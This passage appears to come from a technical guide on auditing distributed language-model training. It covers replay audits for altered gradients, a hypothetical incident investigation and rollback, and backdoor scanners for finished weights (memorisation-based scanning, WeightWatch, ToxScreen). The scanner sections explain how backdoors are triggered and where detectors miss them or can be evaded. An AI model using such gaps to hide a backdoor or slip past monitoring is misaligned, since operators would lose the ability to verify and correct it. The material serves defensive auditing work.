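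An imperfect check also weakens the audit. If it recognises an altered step with probability d, the chance of missing all m altered steps becomes (1 − pd)^m. With d at 50%, a 5% audit misses all 100 altered steps about 8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a perfect check. This assumes that the check's errors are independent. If the check always misses a particular kind of change, auditing more steps doesn't help detect it.

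The audit rate also determines how long tampering continues before anyone notices. If an attacker alters every step from some point onwards, a 1% audit with perfect detection takes 100 steps on average to sample an altered one, and a 5% audit takes 20. The auditor also has to finish each replay promptly, because a backlog of several thousand steps would leave the model training on altered updates until the replay was done.

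Operators can improve their chance of catching tampering by auditing some sites more heavily. With ten equal sites, checking 10% of one site's steps takes only 1% of the run's computation. If that site altered 100 of its updates, the chance of missing them all falls from 37% to about 0.003%. Operators can use each site's running totals to decide where to concentrate these audits. They should still keep a minimum audit rate for every site and not lower it after a long clean record, because an intruder may arrive late in the run and replaying earlier steps provides no evidence about later ones.

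## Investigating an alarm and judging a checkpoint

When a replay or an authentication check fails, the operator knows that two values differ but not why. The cause could be a failing chip, mismatched software or someone altering the run, and each needs a different fix. Training systems routinely overwrite saved states and restart machines, which can quickly destroy the evidence. The operator should therefore save the evidence first, then isolate the suspect machine or link, repeat the step elsewhere, and only then choose a checkpoint to resume from.

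### A failed replay under normal curves

In a hypothetical run of 100,000 steps, five sites, A to E, use the same type of GPU and deterministic software and average their gradients at every step. Each site signs its gradient along with hashes of the data and parameters it used. The operator replays each site's gradient with 2% probability at every step, and the software saves a checkpoint every 500 steps.

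At step 62,400, the replay of site C's gradient doesn't match the original. The difference between them is 0.8% of the gradient's length and almost perpendicular to the gradient, so the norm changed by only about 0.003%. The training and validation losses look normal, and audits of the other four sites find nothing wrong.

By the time the auditor finishes the replay, the run has reached step 62,430. The operator stops the automatic deletion of checkpoints and copies the starting state of step 62,400, the assigned batch, all five signed gradients and the average that the sites applied. The operator also has to save the buffer of the last ten starting states immediately, because ten more steps would overwrite it. The operator collects login and network records and a copy of each site's software, and stores everything where no site's administrators can change it. Someone has to copy the memory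 of site C's machines before any restart, because an alteration made only in memory leaves nothing on disk.

Next, the operator removes site C from the averaging and revokes its keys, which an intruder may have copied. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* likewise recommends isolating suspect machines before looking for the exact cause of an ordinary fault. When quick tests can't single out one machine, ByteDance's system removes a whole group of machines that work together, including healthy ones, because a longer search would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

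During the investigation, the operator should freeze the software and leave site C's machines disconnected but running. ByteDance's engineers save time by adding pending code changes when a failure forces a restart, but here new code would give the investigators one more possible cause to rule out. The other sites can pause or continue, but if they continue, they build on parameters that already contain the wrong gradient.

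The auditor then replays step 62,400 on a machine at site A and on another that none of the five sites controls. Both results match the first replay, so the auditor's hardware isn't at fault. Site C's signed record matches the gradient that the other sites received, so the link didn't alter it, and the hash of site C's data matches the assigned batch. The remaining possible causes are site C's chips, its software, or someone who controls its machines.

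### Separating the three explanations

A symptom alone is weak evidence of its cause. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, engineers traced 41 of 62 illegal memory access incidents to user code and the other 21 to infrastructure. Among jobs that hung, they traced 5 to user code and 21 to infrastructure.

Swapping hardware and software is more informative. The auditor runs the approved software from a separate disk on site C's GPUs, and runs a copy of site C's software on healthy GPUs with no network connection.

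| Test | Hardware fault | Software mismatch | Deliberate alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software on site C's GPUs | Error recurs on one device, though perhaps rarely | Correct result | Usually a correct result |
| Site C's software on healthy GPUs | Correct result | Same wrong result every time | Wrong result if the copy contains the altered code, otherwise correct |
| Other machines with the same software version | Correct results | Same error | Depends on how many machines the intruder reached |
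| Change and login records | No relevant change | An approved update or setting explains the difference | A file, login or setting that nobody can account for |

Suppose the ten saved starting states show that site C sent a wrong gradient in eight of the last ten steps. The auditor then runs 200 replays on site C's GPUs with the approved software, and all of them give the correct result. A fault that gives a wrong result once in 1,000 replays would pass all 200 about 82% of the time, so the replays don't rule out a rare fault. But a fault that rare would almost never cause eight errors in ten steps, and even a fault with a 2% error rate would pass all 200 replays less than 2% of the time. Faulty hardware is therefore an unlikely explanation, provided that the GPUs ran under their usual load during the replays. This condition matters because Ma and colleagues found a node whose error rate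 changed with its workload.

A software mismatch can easily make a replay fail while the curves look normal. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that left the loss and gradient norm close to those of a correct program. The losses took 4,000 iterations, or more than six hours, to differ by 3%. The program was choosing the wrong word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, when it split the embedding layer across several GPUs.

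TTrace, their debugging system, needs only one training step to find such a bug. It runs the suspect program and a trusted single-GPU version with the same parameters and data, then compares the inputs and outputs of each part of the model. It calculates the relative error for each comparison, as Ma and colleagues did for gradients. To estimate how much of this error rounding could cause, TTrace reruns the trusted version with its inputs changed by about the size of a rounding error. An error well above the resulting threshold indicates a bug. Because an early error spreads to later layers, TTrace then locates the bug by giving each part the same inputs in both programs and checking which part's output still differs.

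Jiang and colleagues found 11 known bugs and three new ones this way in Megatron-LM, a widely used training framework. The method depends on a correct reference, so it would miss an error that both programs share. It also locates wrong code but doesn't reveal how the code got there.

Suppose site C's software reproduces the wrong gradient bit for bit on healthy GPUs, and the auditor traces the error to one library. If an engineer installed an official release of that library under an approved change, and other machines with that release make the same error, a software mismatch is by far the most likely explanation. If the library file matches no published release and nobody can account for it, the operator should treat the case as deliberate alteration. Comparing gradients can show that the code computes a wrong one, but evidence of intent has to come from access records and interviews.

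### Resuming, rolling back or discarding

If nobody can account for the library, the operator needs a checkpoint from before the first altered step but can't tell from the failed audit when that step was. If site C had altered 80% of its gradients from the start of the tampering, a 2% audit would have caught one within about 190 steps with 95% probability. The tampering would then have begun after about step 62,210, and the checkpoint at step 62,000 would be safe.

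That estimate assumes a constant rate, which an intruder has no reason to maintain. Site C last restarted at step 61,100, and the last independent confirmation of its software was just before that. The operator therefore chooses the checkpoint at step 61,000, which discards 1,430 steps, or about 1.4% of the run.

Retraining from there also helps show when the tampering began. A trusted machine takes over site C's share of the data, and the operator compares the hash of each new gradient with the one the original site signed. Suppose the first mismatch is site C's hash at step 61,730. The tampering then began 670 steps before the failed audit, so it was almost certainly less frequent at first. After that mismatch, the two runs have different parameters, so even the honest sites' hashes stop matching. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a smaller version of this check,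 in which engineers go back several steps after some planned restarts and confirm that the loss repeats bit for bit.

The retraining begins at step 61,000, so it doesn't verify earlier steps. The evidence for those comes from the 2% audits, which by then have covered about 6,100 of the five sites' 305,000 gradients. An intruder may have been at site C before the restart, so it makes sense to replay some randomly chosen earlier intervals too.

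A rollback has to restore the optimizer's running averages along with the parameters, because those averages retain part of each altered gradient. In a run like Covenant-72B, it must also restore the remainder that each participant keeps after compression. Before training resumes, site C needs clean software and new keys.

If the operator subtracted the known errors from the current parameters, the effects of those errors on later steps would remain, because each later step computed its gradient from parameters that were already wrong. Nobody could reproduce the resulting model by replaying the training steps, either.

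Continuing from the current state is reasonable if the wrong value never reached the model, for example because the receivers rejected a message with an invalid tag. It can also be reasonable after a small, confirmed hardware error, since most models that Ma and colleagues fine-tuned on faulty machines scored about as well as those fine-tuned on healthy ones. The training record should still mark the affected steps as wrong.

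Discarding the run makes sense when the operator can't find a checkpoint with a trustworthy history. This can happen if someone at the compromised site could rewrite both the checkpoints and their hashes, or if the software deleted the older checkpoints. More training isn't a dependable way to clean a suspect model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived several kinds of safety training, and training against hostile inputs made them harder to detect.

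### Scanning the finished weights

Operators who can't reconstruct the history may still have the finished weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for Microsoft that looks for backdoors in a model's files without knowing the trigger. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training examples, including the poisoned ones. It works as follows:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. A backdoored model often repeats its poisoned examples, including the trigger.
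2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings they share.
3. It scores pieces of those strings as possible triggers. A piece ranks higher if the model pays little attention to it while reading the rest of the prompt, if it makes the output more predictable, and if it makes the model's usual answer less likely.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

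The tests covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) that a trigger made repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and five of the six that wrote insecure code when they saw the trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though Bullwinkel and colleagues report that result only for the fixed-phrase test. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

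The detection rate is also less general than it looks, because the 41 models all had the same trigger and the same hostile phrase, although they differed in size, fine-tuning method and random seed. Half of the examples in the fixed-phrase training data contained the trigger, which probably made them easier to memorise. The last step also needs a way to score the harmful behaviour, and the scanner can score only repetitive answers and insecure code. An auditor worried about biased advice would have to add a scoring method for it.

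The scanner missed five models, three of them because it ranked parts of the hostile phrase above the trigger. In two of those three cases, the top candidate contained the entire phrase, so a person reading the list would probably have become suspicious. Auditors should therefore read the candidates even when the scanner reports no backdoor.

Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify a model. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and did not test ones that vary with context. They also assume the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Nobody has shown that a backdoor planted by altering gradients during pre-training would leave memorised examples for the scanner to find.

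*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation idea on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the backdoor. The test covered only free sampling, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that the approach is weak when the trigger is a topic or attitude.

### Monitoring changes in the weights

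Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. For a layer with weights W, they calculate

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits the change in a weight matrix into separate directions and orders them by strength σ. WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions u from each of two weight matrices in every layer. While the model processes ordinary requests, WeightWatch records the range of cosines between the model's activations and each direction. It flags a request if a cosine falls outside its range, then widens the range to include it.

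If n ordinary requests arrive in random order, the latest has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest along a given direction. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm under this rule is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so after 100,000 requests that chance is at most about 2.6%.

The tests covered nine combinations of fine-tuning method and trigger. WeightWatch flagged 56% to 100% of answers to requests with a trigger, and at most 1.04% of ordinary requests. It flagged nearly all triggered answers from models backdoored through reinforcement learning. It did worse on models whose fine-tuning had changed every parameter, flagging 56% and 73% of triggered answers for two of the three trigger types. These rates count individual answers, so they aren't comparable with Microsoft's rate, which counts models detected.

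WeightWatch detects a backdoor only when a request contains the trigger. An auditor who tests a checkpoint on ordinary text may therefore miss the backdoor, although the monitor could still detect it after release. If triggered requests arrive while the monitor is setting its normal range, later ones may not stand out. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that an adversary who knows about the method can evade it.

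The method needs the base model's weights, which makes it hard to use in pre-training. An auditor could use an earlier checkpoint as the base, but the difference between the two sets of weights would contain everything the model had legitimately learned since then, so a small alteration might not appear among the 20 strongest directions. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried using the finished weights alone, and detection ranged from perfect on some models to little better than chance on others.

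### Why a clean scan is weak evidence

For *ToxScreen*, the most extensive test of trigger searches, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. No method found every backdoor reliably. The best one inserted about 24,000 candidate tokens into test prompts and ranked them by how often they caused the harmful behaviour. It ranked the true trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, but the researchers had put the trigger in the candidate list themselves, and a real auditor's list may not include it.

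Some backdoored models also misbehaved in response to many unrelated tokens. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of random candidates caused the harmful result, so a high rank did not distinguish the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious even if the auditor never finds the trigger. One of their backdoors had no special word and made the model speak negatively whenever a particular person came up.

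Other methods have similar gaps. Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, without running either model. That paper, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, also reports that the method can be defeated. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes a backdoor that responds only when two separate phrases appear together. A search that tries one phrase at a time could miss it.

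These gaps can make a clean scan much less informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a suspect checkpoint contains a backdoor. If the scanner misses 12% of backdoors and never raises false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%. If half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 5.9%. If all of them are, it stays at 10%. The auditor usually doesn't know which of these cases applies.

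Tampering can also make the model slightly worse at a task or less likely to refuse certain requests without creating a backdoor, in which case a search for triggers would have nothing to find. Replay would still detect the wrong gradient, although it can't show that the assigned data was harmless. A scan can therefore usefully supplement a verified training record, but it can't replace one.

### What an auditor can certify

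An auditor should certify only what the surviving records support. In the hypothetical run, the auditor recomputed 2% of the gradients up to step 61,000 and found no errors. If 150 of the gradients had been wrong, the audits would have had about a 5% chance of missing them all. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the sites sent fewer than about 150 wrong gradients in that part of the run. This assumes that nobody could predict which gradients the auditor would choose and that recomputing a wrong gradient always reveals the error.

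| Evidence available | What the auditor can state | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Every step recomputed exactly | The weights follow from the stated data, code and starting point | Whether the data or code was harmful |
| Random replays, with every message and average checked | An upper limit on the number of wrong gradients, with a confidence level | Whether a few altered gradients escaped |
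| Signed logs and checkpoints, no replays | The files haven't changed since the sites signed them | Whether the signed values were correct |
| Finished weights and a clean scan | The named scan found no backdoor | How the weights came about, and any behaviour the scan can't detect |

If the sites lost the states they saved between steps 31,000 and 34,500, the certificate should list those 3,500 steps separately as unverified and exclude them from the confidence statement. Successful audits of later steps don't verify the missing ones, because an honest site can correctly compute a gradient from parameters that someone altered earlier. If the checkpoint at step 31,000 and the assigned data survive, the auditor can recompute the missing steps and compare the result with the checkpoint at step 34,500. Otherwise, the auditor can certify only that the sampled later steps were correct given the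 parameters they started from.
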